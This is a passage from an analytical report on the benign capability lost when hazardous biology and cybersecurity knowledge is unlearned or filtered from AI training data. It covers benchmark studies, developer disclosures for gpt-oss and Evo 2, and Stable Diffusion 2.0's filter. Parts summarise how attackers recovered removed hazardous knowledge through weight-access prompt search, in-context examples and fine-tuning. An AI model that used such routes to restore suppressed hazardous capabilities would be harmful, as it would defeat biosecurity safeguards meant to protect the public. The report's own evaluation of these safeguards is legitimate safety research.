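A fall of 3.2 points in the average score would be noticeable, but it wouldn't show whether scores had collapsed in four subjects or slipped a little in all 57. The difference matters greatly to a virology laboratory, because how much capability it loses depends on the subjects it works in. Developers could publish the score for each subject, but even those scores are too coarse to show some losses within a subject.

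### Boundary questions

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* tests models on "boundary questions", which are harmless but very close to the hazardous ones. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, list 25 categories in each field, and write four harmless questions per category, or 100 per field. For biology, they told it to match WMDP's technical depth and style, to ask about mechanisms, structure, evolution and diagnosis, and to avoid anything like a recipe.

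The researchers applied RMU and four other unlearning methods to two open-weight models. ELM trains the model to write as a novice in the subject would, and NPO treats hazardous text as an example of a bad answer. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and OrthoGrad adjusts each training step so that it interferes less with the retain set. These are the biology results for Zephyr-7B, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

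| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

The losses the paper reports in percent, such as 51 percent for RMU on boundary questions, are percentage points, not relative changes. Comparing each loss with the model's original margin over guessing is more informative. RMU removed 84 percent of that margin on the hazardous questions, 70 percent on the boundary questions and only 6 percent on school and college biology. It therefore reduced performance on harmless questions near the target almost as much as on the target itself, and neither MMLU overall nor its biology subjects showed much of this loss.

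The same model's score on the cybersecurity boundary questions fell from 96 to 46 percent, while its score on related MMLU subjects fell by only 4.5 points. ELM had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B, whose score fell by 59 points on the cybersecurity boundary questions but only 6 points on MMLU overall and 4 on the related subjects.

General benchmarks did show some of the losses. NPO lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 16 points, which any developer would notice. RMU lowered Llama's score by 20 points in the biology experiment, although Tamirisa and colleagues found a loss of only 1.5 points with RMU on a model of the same name and size. *Stress Testing* used a published RMU version of Zephyr but its own settings for Llama, so poor settings are a likely explanation for Llama's larger loss.

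No method removed the hazardous knowledge while leaving the boundary knowledge intact. SimNPO preserved more boundary knowledge on Zephyr than any other method, but it also left more hazardous knowledge in place. Across both models and both fields, every method that lowered the hazardous score below 30 percent also lowered the boundary score to 57 percent or less.

#### What the boundary questions measure

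The boundary questions seem to be much easier than intended. They are supposed to be at doctoral level, yet Zephyr originally got 98 percent of the biology ones right, compared with 72 percent on school and college biology questions. Llama got all 100. The wrong options may be easy to rule out, which is a common fault in multiple-choice questions written by language models.

If so, the 51-point fall may mean that RMU disrupts how the model processes any question that looks like virology, so that it can no longer rule out even a silly answer. That is still a serious loss for someone with a virology question, but it doesn't mean that the model forgot half of what an expert knows, and the test is weak evidence about knowledge at the level of a working scientist. The sample is also only 100 questions, so a score of 47 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is far too small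 to explain the drop but large enough to make the gap between ELM's 28 and NPO's 26 meaningless.

Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model. When the researchers put other boundary questions and their answers at the start of the prompt, the ELM version of Zephyr's score on the biology boundary questions rose from 28 to 93 percent. A vaccine researcher could do the same, but so could an attacker, because questions and answers from school and college biology raised that model's WMDP-Bio score from 27 to 56 percent. Examples lowered the RMU version's boundary score from 47 to 25 percent.

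OrthoGrad did even worse on Llama. An automated prompt search that requires access to the weights raised the WMDP-Bio score from 27 to 62 percent, close to the original 69. Under ordinary prompts, the model still answered only 38 percent of the boundary questions. An attacker with the weights can therefore reverse most of the intended loss, while ordinary users still face all of the unintended loss.

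### Losses by distance from the target

Boundary questions and MMLU measure two points, one very near the target and one mostly far away. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the range between them. They took 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each one, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions about each article. The ripple effect at distance x is

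R(x) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after]

over all topics at that distance from the target. For influenza B virus, the closest articles include other influenza viruses. Further out come rhinoviruses, then herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and beyond about the 500th article the subjects are unrelated, such as lists of films. Paid volunteers mostly agreed with the ranking when one article was very close to the topic and the other distant.

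The researchers tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, circuit breaking and TAR. All eight lowered accuracy most on topics near the target and less on distant ones, though each had some effect even there. ELM's losses shrank smoothly with distance. TAR's losses were steep and persisted at every distance, which fits the general loss seen in other tests. For ELM and RMU, each method's curve looked nearly the same across four model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

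However, Rinberg and colleagues also found that the methods suppressed the nearest neighbours much less than the WMDP questions. Even on questions about the same topic, performance fell less if the wording was different. This seems to conflict with the boundary results, where RMU damaged performance on neighbouring questions almost as much as on hazardous ones.

The wording of the questions may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions to resemble WMDP, whereas the *RippleBench* questions came from Wikipedia facts. If unlearning partly suppresses the model's answers to a style of question, a test that copies that style will show a larger loss. The loss might then be smaller than 51 points for a scientist who asks about the same subject in her own words.

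*RippleBench* also has a flaw that could make knowledge of neighbouring topics look better preserved than it is. The correct answer is B or C in 82 percent of its questions. A broken model that always chose C would score 44 percent, well above the 25 percent it would get on a balanced test. The researchers point out that this doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after unlearning on the same questions, but it does affect comparisons with WMDP scores.

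### Searching for knowledge holes

Multiple-choice tests also miss failures that appear only when a model has to write an answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model had answered well but answered badly after unlearning. They call these failures knowledge holes.

For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 hazardous biology texts and had a language model write harmless questions about those keywords. They then removed invalid questions and any that the hazardous texts could help answer, leaving 105 of the 1,000 questions.

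To find failures further away, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The steps were:

1. A language model rewrites a starting question into a new one.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
3. Another language model judges the exchange and gives a reward from 0 to 10. An invalid question earns 0, a valid question with a gibberish answer earns 10, and other valid questions earn more the worse the answer is.
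4. Training makes the question-writer more likely to produce questions that earn high rewards, with a bonus for questions unlike its earlier ones.

The researchers kept the questions that earned a 10 and applied the same checks for validity and overlap with the hazardous texts. After they removed near-duplicates, 75 questions remained for RMU.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. On the keyword questions, RMU lowered Zephyr's average from 7.848 to 4.495, and 46 percent of the answers got a 1. On the searched questions, the average fell from 7.747 to 1.040, and nearly 99 percent got a 1. Scores on standard tests barely changed. MMLU fell from 58.5 to 57.4 percent and MT-Bench from 7.26 to 6.96, while TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed the same. When asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, Zephyr after RMU produced a string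 of unconnected words.

#### How the methods compare

Ko and colleagues tested three other methods on a different model, Mistral-7B, with 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons as the forget set. NPOGD, a version of NPO, reduced scores the least on both the keyword questions and MT-Bench. It lowered the average on the keyword questions from 7.3 to 3.7, while LLMU and GAKL, which both train the model to predict harmful text badly, lowered it to 3.5 and 2.3. RMU lost slightly less than any of them on its own keyword questions, but the models and targets were too different for a fair comparison.

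The failures also differed in subject. Nearly all the failures that the search found for RMU were about viruses, vaccines, diagnosis and treatment, so they are a spillover loss. The other methods also failed on food, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". Such failures are a general loss, even though the MMLU score had fallen by less than 2 points.

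#### How often users would meet the holes

The searched questions were selected because the unlearned model had already failed them, so a 99 percent failure rate is almost guaranteed. The search identifies some of the gaps in the model's abilities, but it can't show how often users would encounter them.

The keyword questions are better evidence because the researchers wrote them without looking at how the unlearned model would respond. The 46 percent failure rate on those questions is therefore unlikely to come from searching for failures. But the keywords came from hazardous biology texts, so the questions are closer to what a virology laboratory would ask than to what most users would, and an ordinary user might not notice a problem for months.

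The size of these losses also varies between training runs. When the researchers repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time training all of the model's weights, the average score on the keyword questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, while average MT-Bench scores hardly changed. A developer would therefore need to test the model it plans to release, since another run of the same method may have caused different losses.

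#### Trying to fill the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to restore the lost answers by fine-tuning the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. Its average score on the keyword questions returned to more than 7. But the fine-tuning also brought back harmful answers for 10 percent of the forget set with one training method and 90 percent with another, and a new search found other questions that the model failed.

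They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds the model gave no harmful answers, but its average on the keyword questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then to 2.4 and 4.7. The search kept finding questions with an average score of about 1.1. At least for this method, protecting some benign knowledge seems to shift the damage to other benign knowledge.

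A later experiment, on models that process images as well as text, was more successful. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used benign prompts that shared only general patterns with the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B". RMU reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer quality on these prompts by more than 79 percent, while the model's general scores fell modestly.

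The researchers' own method tries to separate common sentence patterns from the harmful content and leave the patterns alone. It kept over 98 percent of the original answer quality, and none of the harmful test questions drew a harmful answer. That suggests better engineering can prevent much of this damage. However, losing the ability to write instructions is a different problem from losing immunology, which shares facts as well as phrasing with the hazardous domain. Testing with harmful questions also doesn't show whether the unlearning would survive fine-tuning.

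### Whether the lost knowledge is dual-use

Some of the losses these tests count as spillover may be intended. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and benign knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A question about how a toxin enters a cell may be harmless in an exam and still draw on facts that an attacker needs. The boundary questions are especially open to this objection because GPT-5.2 derived their categories from WMDP. No human expert checked the biology questions, and three language models, including GPT-5.2, judged whether they were correct and safe.

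RMU made Zephyr fail 51 more of the 100 biology questions. For the objection to bring the spillover below 10 points, at least 42 of those 51 would have to be hazardous. The question about how virology relates to medicine is not dual-use on any sensible definition. A human expert did check the cybersecurity questions and found them safe, and RMU still caused a 50-point loss on them.

Some of the 51-point loss is almost certainly spillover, but nobody knows exactly how much. A panel of biosecurity experts could settle most of this in a few days by sorting 100 questions, though they would disagree about some. Researchers already disagree about MMLU's virology questions, which *Mark, Don't Erase* counts as useful knowledge to preserve.

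### Missing tests of filtered models

All of this evidence comes from unlearning. No one seems to have published a test that uses boundary questions, questions graded by distance or a search for knowledge holes on a model with filtered pretraining data. The strongest evidence of hidden spillover therefore doesn't apply directly to filtering, which is the more durable safeguard.

The tests run on filtered models so far would probably miss such losses. Besides MMLU, O'Brien and colleagues measured general performance with PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). A model could lose all its knowledge of immunology and still score the same on these three tests.

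A test can also miss losses when the program that defines it also selects the training data. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with extra training that pushes a model away from medical text. One classifier selected the training data and defined some of the test sets, and the researchers acknowledge that the two may share blind spots. If the classifier mislabels veterinary advice as medicine, the model may never learn it and the benign test set won't include it. *DETER* also used outside texts and benchmarks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

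Filtering may not cause losses as large as RMU's. RMU's noise would be expected to produce gibberish about virology when it spreads to text that resembles the forget set. Filtering adds no noise, so a filtered model should still write fluently about viruses, though it may know less and make more mistakes. However, a filter that removes articles about vaccines could leave gaps that more careful unlearning would avoid.

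Finding out would take fairly little effort, since the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and the *RippleBench* questions are public. The main difficulty is that the unfiltered model is weak, so researchers would need to focus on questions it reliably gets right.

### Textbook questions and expert work

Researchers have also argued online about how precise filtering can be. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse wrote that the company had considered filtering to protect against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only text directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on models' capabilities in those fields, and that a larger effect would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science.

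A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that the group's filter had brought WMDP scores close to chance without a notable loss in MMLU's biology subjects. In the researcher's experience, much also depends on what replaces the discarded text, and extra general biology text made up for most of the loss of benign knowledge. The researcher asked whether Anthropic had tried adding such text, how careful its filter was, and whether it had run the broad-filtering experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher also asked how much adjacent knowledge the models had lost, and whether the tests used textbook-style questions or practical tasks that experts had designed.

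Anthropic's published experiment supports the claim about narrow filtering. Its filter lowered a model's score on the harmful-capability test from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing yields 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. No published measurements support the claim that a stronger filter would ruin a model for science, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are some evidence against it. But those models are much weaker than Anthropic's, and nobody has tested them on scientific work.

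Other participants doubted that perfect separation is possible in principle, because a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from the benign ones. Rinberg and colleagues cite a similar argument from Barez and colleagues that if a model can rebuild a capability from harmless fragments, removing the capability completely would require removing the fragments too. This matters more for frontier models than for the small models in the filtering experiments, which struggle with ordinary exam questions.

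The two sides could both be right, because small losses on an exam add up over a long task. In an invented example, a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If a safeguard lowers the model's success rate per step from 95 to 90 percent, its chance of finishing the task falls from 36 to 12 percent. The laboratory would find that the model fails two-thirds of the tasks it used to complete, even though a textbook exam would show a loss of 5 points.

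A textbook exam could instead overstate how much a laboratory loses from filtering, because real tasks allow the model to look things up. A model that lacks a fact about viral vectors but can find and understand the right paper may lose very little on a week-long task. The exam would then also overstate the protection against an attacker with the same tools. The Anthropic employee expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research.

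Researchers could measure these losses more directly by giving scientists the same model with and without the safeguard, along with their usual tools, and comparing how often the scientists finish benign tasks such as designing a diagnostic test or working out why a cell culture died. Researchers could publish these results in full, but they would have to keep the matching tests of dangerous work private, for the same reason that WMDP contains no red questions.

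## What developers have accepted in released models

When developers release a model, they reveal something about which capability losses they will accept. The main evidence is the documentation they publish with it, which varies greatly in how much it reports. OpenAI reduced the hazardous biology in its open-weight models' training data and published little about the effect. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, removed a class of viruses from its training data and published tests of what the model could no longer do.

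### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the removal of hazardous knowledge in one sentence. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The card's account of pretraining doesn't cover how the filters work, how much text they removed or how the removal affected the models.

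According to a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This is much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which discarded every document it flagged. A model that reads half as much text on a subject should know at least as much about it as it would have halfway through normal training, so the compute slowdown should be no more than about twofold. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold in Rathi and Radford's largest model. Halving whole datasets is also imprecise, since much of the discarded text was presumably ordinary biology.

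To estimate the effect of halving the biology data for gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model for which OpenAI had not halved the data. The two models do about equally well on general science and mathematics tests. The researchers trained both to stop refusing, so that a refusal would not look like ignorance, and expected o4-mini to do better at biology. The models did about equally well at biology too, and the researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

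The comparison is not a controlled test, because the two models could differ in many other ways that hide a capability loss. It also covers only the halving. The CBRN filters are older than either model, so OpenAI may have used them on o4-mini's data too. If it did, the comparison cannot show how the filters affected capability.

Other results also suggest that gpt-oss lost little capability. OpenAI tested several versions on 350 questions about why virology experiments had failed, and all of them beat the human average of 40 percent. The models could search the web during this test, so it doesn't show how much virology their weights contain. But gpt-oss also kept up with rival open-weight models without web search, and on most of the biology tests the best rival score was equal or close to its own. Its health scores were also high, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's stronger closed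 model o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations.

OpenAI therefore accepted the use of a filter, but it's not clear that the filter reduced the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the results may depend on the details of how a developer does it.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b didn't depend on the model lacking knowledge of biology. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars by fine-tuning the model to be as good at hazardous biology as they could make it. Their training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version was below the company's threshold for "High" biological capability. OpenAI also found that existing open-weight models came close to the fine-tuned version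 on most of the tests.

The second finding suggests that attackers would gain little from gpt-oss because they could already download a similar model. A developer that reasons this way has little reason to accept a safeguard that reduces its model's capabilities, unless that model is well ahead of other open-weight models.

### Biological models without viruses

Some developers of biological models have accepted much larger narrow losses. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences roughly as language models learn from text. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers, who include the Arc Institute, Stanford University and NVIDIA, trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life and published the weights, code and training data.

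Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but include bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. Outside experts had raised concerns about misuse after the first Evo model, which had the same exclusion, was released, and the team worked with them on the safeguards for Evo 2.

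The preprint reports three tests of the intended loss:

- Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses badly.
- Its estimates of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements. Its estimates for bacterial and human proteins were about as good as those of leading protein models.
- When the researchers tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses, the results matched the real sequences no better than chance.

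The developers present these failures as evidence that the exclusion worked. They also treat the exclusion as a selling point, or at least don't hide it. NVIDIA lists it under "Safety" in a table of Evo 2's main features, next to the model's size and the amount of DNA the model can read at once.

The tests show that Evo 2 performs poorly on these viruses, but not how well it would have performed if its training data had included them. Viruses are hard to model anyway. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model built for viruses, notes that they evolve so fast that related sequences may have little in common. It attributes the limited use of the Evo models in virology to technical and biosafety constraints. Measuring the loss fairly would require training a second Evo 2 on data that includes the viruses, which would be expensive and would create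 the model that the developers wanted to avoid.

The exclusion is also much broader than the danger it addresses. It covers every virus of plants, insects and fungi, although *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, describes it as covering viruses that can infect human cells. Plant scientists who study tomato viruses and gene therapists who work with harmless viral vectors lose as much as someone who studies Ebola. For a language model, this would be called a large spillover loss. Brixi and colleagues tested the exclusion's effect mainly on human viruses, where they wanted the model to fail.

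They warn that further training for a specific task could get around the exclusion. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of biosecurity risks, reports that people have already fine-tuned open biological models on restricted data. The review also cites experts who doubt that leaving pathogens out of the training data limits dangerous design work much, because the design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If they are right, the exclusion makes the models less useful to virologists without hindering attackers much.

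#### Developers who disagreed

ESM3 is a family of protein models. Its developer excluded viral sequences from the training data of the open version, ESM3-open, but not from that of the other versions. The developer apparently thought the resulting loss of capability was worth accepting only in the version that anyone could download.

The developers of Protein Set Transformer (PST), a model for studying viruses, kept eukaryotic viruses in its training data. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that only 0.2 percent of the viruses in the training data infect humans, and that only four of those are on the American government's list of bioterrorism agents. The model also didn't learn which host each virus infects. For these reasons, the developers judged the risk of contributing to a human pandemic to be low. The usual exclusion of eukaryotic viruses would also have defeated their purpose, since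 without them the model could cover little except bacteriophages.

These choices fit Leike's argument that how much a performance tax matters depends on the customers who care about the lost capability. Most people who use Evo 2 to study human genes or bacteria lose nothing they need, while almost everyone who uses PST would lose something.

Filtering is also easier for DNA than for text. Genome databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a class of viruses by name with few mistakes. Text about viruses is scattered across news stories, textbooks and medical advice, and no label marks the hazardous parts. The Evo 2 case shows that some developers will accept a severe narrow loss, but it doesn't show that a developer of a general-purpose chatbot would accept a similar loss along with more damage to the model's other capabilities.

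### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues surveyed the documents for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, with one family per organisation. They recorded how much each developer wrote about choosing training data for safety.

| Disclosure about safe training data | Models |
|---|---|
| Dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
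| About a paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) |

Six of the ten documents mention selecting data for safety, so at most six developers disclosed removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining data. The number may be lower, because selecting data for safety can also mean removing pornography or abusive language, and some of the descriptions concern the examples used in later safety training. None of the ten documents mentions training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm.

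Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. A company may filter its data without disclosing it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that companies stay silent because they don't want to help competitors and because they worry that details of their training data could lead to copyright lawsuits.

Developers published few relevant test results. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the disclosures of three major developers. Meta reported that it had evaluated its Llama models for CBRN risks but did not disclose its methods or results. Alibaba published a short safety test of Qwen-2.5 that covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models.

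The survey ends in October 2025 and includes no model from Meta, Mistral, Moonshot or Xiaomi. It therefore cannot show whether the leading open-weight models of 2026 lack any hazardous knowledge, or whether their developers have become more open about it.

#### Whether anyone has published the cost

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues claimed in *Deep Ignorance* that some companies had reported filtering for safety, but none had disclosed its method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the effect on capabilities. Wallace and colleagues' paper on gpt-oss, from the same month, is a partial exception. It gives an approximate amount for some of the biology datasets and a rough comparison with another model, but it doesn't name the datasets or give the total amount removed, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

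Casper, O'Brien and colleagues later made a weaker version of the claim, that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took. For the language models in their survey, the original claim still seems mostly right. Anthropic has published a measured effect of filtering, but for experimental models, not for a released Claude model. Evo 2's developers disclosed much more than any of these companies, because anyone can inspect the training data and see what is missing.

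Open weights let outsiders fill only part of this gap. Anyone can download gpt-oss and test its knowledge of virology. But measuring the capability lost to filtering requires comparing it with a version trained on the unfiltered biology data, and nobody outside OpenAI can test that version, if it exists. A low virology score could result from filtering or from the developer's greater focus on code.

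### Returning the capability to vetted users

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can avoid much of this problem by giving different users different versions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests from the public but allows them from selected organisations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

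In these cases the knowledge is still in the weights, and the safeguards control who can use it. A security company that passes the vetting can use the model for tasks that the public version refuses. The only honest users who lose access are those outside the selected group, such as a student or a small firm that doesn't qualify. The developer can later add a customer who turns out to need the capability or remove one who misuses it.

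A developer can restrict a capability more precisely on its own servers than in downloadable weights, even if it wants no one to have that capability. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. This restriction can cover a few dangerous viruses without affecting the rest of virology. Evo 2's developers couldn't do the same with downloadable weights, because a user could delete a list of forbidden proteins.

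Dombrowski and colleagues point out that access controls cannot protect downloadable weights. To exempt a vaccine laboratory, the developer would have to recognise the laboratory each time it used the model, but a downloaded model runs without contacting the developer. If the developer instead sent the laboratory a complete copy, or the missing module of a GRAM model, the safeguard would depend on the laboratory never leaking the file.

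#### Partial access to weights

Casper and colleagues discuss three technologies that might allow something between open and closed:

- **Split deployment** puts some of a model's layers on the user's computer and keeps the others on the developer's server. The developer can then refuse service, but the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers.
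- **Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure chips, so that a stolen copy won't run elsewhere. It requires specialised equipment that many laboratories can't afford.
- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer run an encrypted model without decrypting it. The developer would publish the encrypted weights and keep the only means of preparing inputs for them. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, so gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times too large.

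A vaccine laboratory might accept split deployment to get the missing virology, but it would have to send data about its work to the developer. Many laboratories would object to that, because privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally. Casper and colleagues also note that none of the three methods counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. They think a developer could use these methods as steps towards a full release and watch for misuse in the meantime. None of the ten developers in their survey reported using a staged release.

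### Cheap, rare or unmeasured

These releases may show that developers will accept narrow capability losses. Evo 2 is the best evidence for this, because its developers knew about a severe loss, published it and released the model anyway. The gpt-oss models are weaker evidence, because OpenAI reused an existing filter, halved some datasets and found no substantial effect. This shows only that OpenAI will accept a safeguard that seems to have almost no downside. It might have made the same choice if the filter had lowered the models' biology scores to chance, but nothing in the release documents tests this.

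The survey is good evidence that few developers disclose narrow losses, but weak evidence about how many refuse them. Four of the ten developers mention no safety selection of training data, and none mentions tamper-resistant training. Several explanations fit this pattern equally well. Developers may have rejected these safeguards because of the lost capability, or because the methods weren't ready. TAR damages general performance so badly that it would be a poor choice for any company. Casper and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to work on safeguards that determined users can eventually remove. A company could also be filtering in secret.

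Developers of language models have most likely not measured the capability losses, or at least have not published their measurements. Accepting a loss implies knowing roughly how large it is. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini is the closest any developer in the survey has come to publishing such a measurement for a released model, but it could have missed a large loss in a small part of biology.

Developers could make the missing measurements with little extra computing, so expense doesn't explain their absence. A developer can train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and test both on questions near the target. Training a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would take roughly 16,000 hours on an H100, the type of chip OpenAI used for gpt-oss. (This estimate assumes six operations per parameter for each token, and chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.) Two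 models would take about 32,000 hours, or about 1.5 percent of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b. A small pair might understate the loss in a large model, but the results would still give users more information than any surveyed developer has published.

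## How users of open-weight models have responded

Developers publish little about what they remove from their models, so users mostly find out through use. The best-documented reaction was to an image generator, because anyone could see the damage its filter had done. For language models, most of the evidence concerns refusals, and users who object to those may never notice that knowledge is missing.

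### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that generates images from text. Its developer, Stability AI, released version 2.0 in November 2022, about three months after the original, and had filtered sexually explicit images out of the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the aim was to prevent child abuse images, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said an open model couldn't contain both children and pornography, so one had to be removed. He added that content is hard to remove from a trained model and much easier to add, which is also the usual argument for filtering before training.

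The intended loss was the ability to make explicit images. Worse pictures of clothed people would be a spillover loss, and worse pictures of landscapes or buildings would be a general loss.

Some users called the filter for explicit images censorship, and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Others were upset that the model no longer imitated named artists, which caused the most anger according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported Mostaque's explanation that this change came from how the new version encodes data. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the part that interprets the user's description, and the old one had learned about many more artists and celebrities. Because the filter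 didn't cause the change, the anger about it is weak evidence about filtering.

Stability AI acknowledged that pictures of ordinary people got worse. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get similar results. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* also describes poorer human figures in general, explicit or not, though it partly blames a wider focus on other subjects. Neither source gives a measurement, and Stability AI had some reason to make version 2.0 sound worse because it was promoting a replacement. But the explanation is plausible, since a model trained on fewer pictures of people has less to learn from. The company said the new dataset had improved pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes, so there is no sign of a general loss.

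#### How version 2.1 relaxed the filter

The filter relied on a detector that scores each image from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for version 2.1. The lower threshold discards any image rated more than 10 percent likely to be explicit, which could easily include holiday photographs, while the higher one discards only images rated almost certain to be explicit.

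Stability AI trained version 2.0 further with the relaxed filter and announced the result on 7 December 2022. The base model received 220,000 training steps on top of the original 1.4 million, about 16 percent more. The company said it had listened to its users, and it reported that the new version rendered anatomy and hands better.

Version 2.1 kept some of the intended loss in the ability to produce unsafe images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* compared several versions in 2024, using prompts that tend to produce such images. An automatic checker gave images an average unsafe score of 0.175 for version 1.5 and 0.100 for version 2.1. Other differences between the versions may explain part of the gap. Without a score for version 2.0, it's also unclear how much protection Stability AI gave up by relaxing the filter.

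Many people kept using the older model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) puts Stable Diffusion 1.5 at more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It gives no figure for version 2.1, and people may have preferred 1.5 for other reasons, such as add-ons that work only with that version. The complaint about anatomy returned with Stable Diffusion 3. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, Reddit users guessed that a lack of adult content in the training data caused the distorted bodies.

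#### What carries over to language models

Stability AI's case fits Leike's argument that performance taxes discourage developers from using safeguards. Users complained about a spillover loss, and the company weakened its filter within weeks. The case also fits the evidence that imprecise filters cause spillover. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology had a threshold of about 0.01, even stricter than the one Stability AI abandoned.

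A spillover loss is much easier to see in pictures than in text. Anyone can tell that a hand has six fingers, but it takes a specialist to see that a fluent paragraph about how a virus enters a cell is wrong. Most people who use an image generator want pictures of people at some point, while few chatbot users need virology. A language model's developer would probably hear fewer complaints about a loss of the same size and feel less pressure to fix it.

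Adding back text on benign virology would also be riskier than adding back images of ordinary people. Stability AI could restore those images without adding much pornography, because a detector can tell most pornographic images from ordinary ones. Text on benign virology may contain some of the same facts as text on dual-use virology, so restoring it could weaken the safeguard.

### Downloads of "uncensored" models

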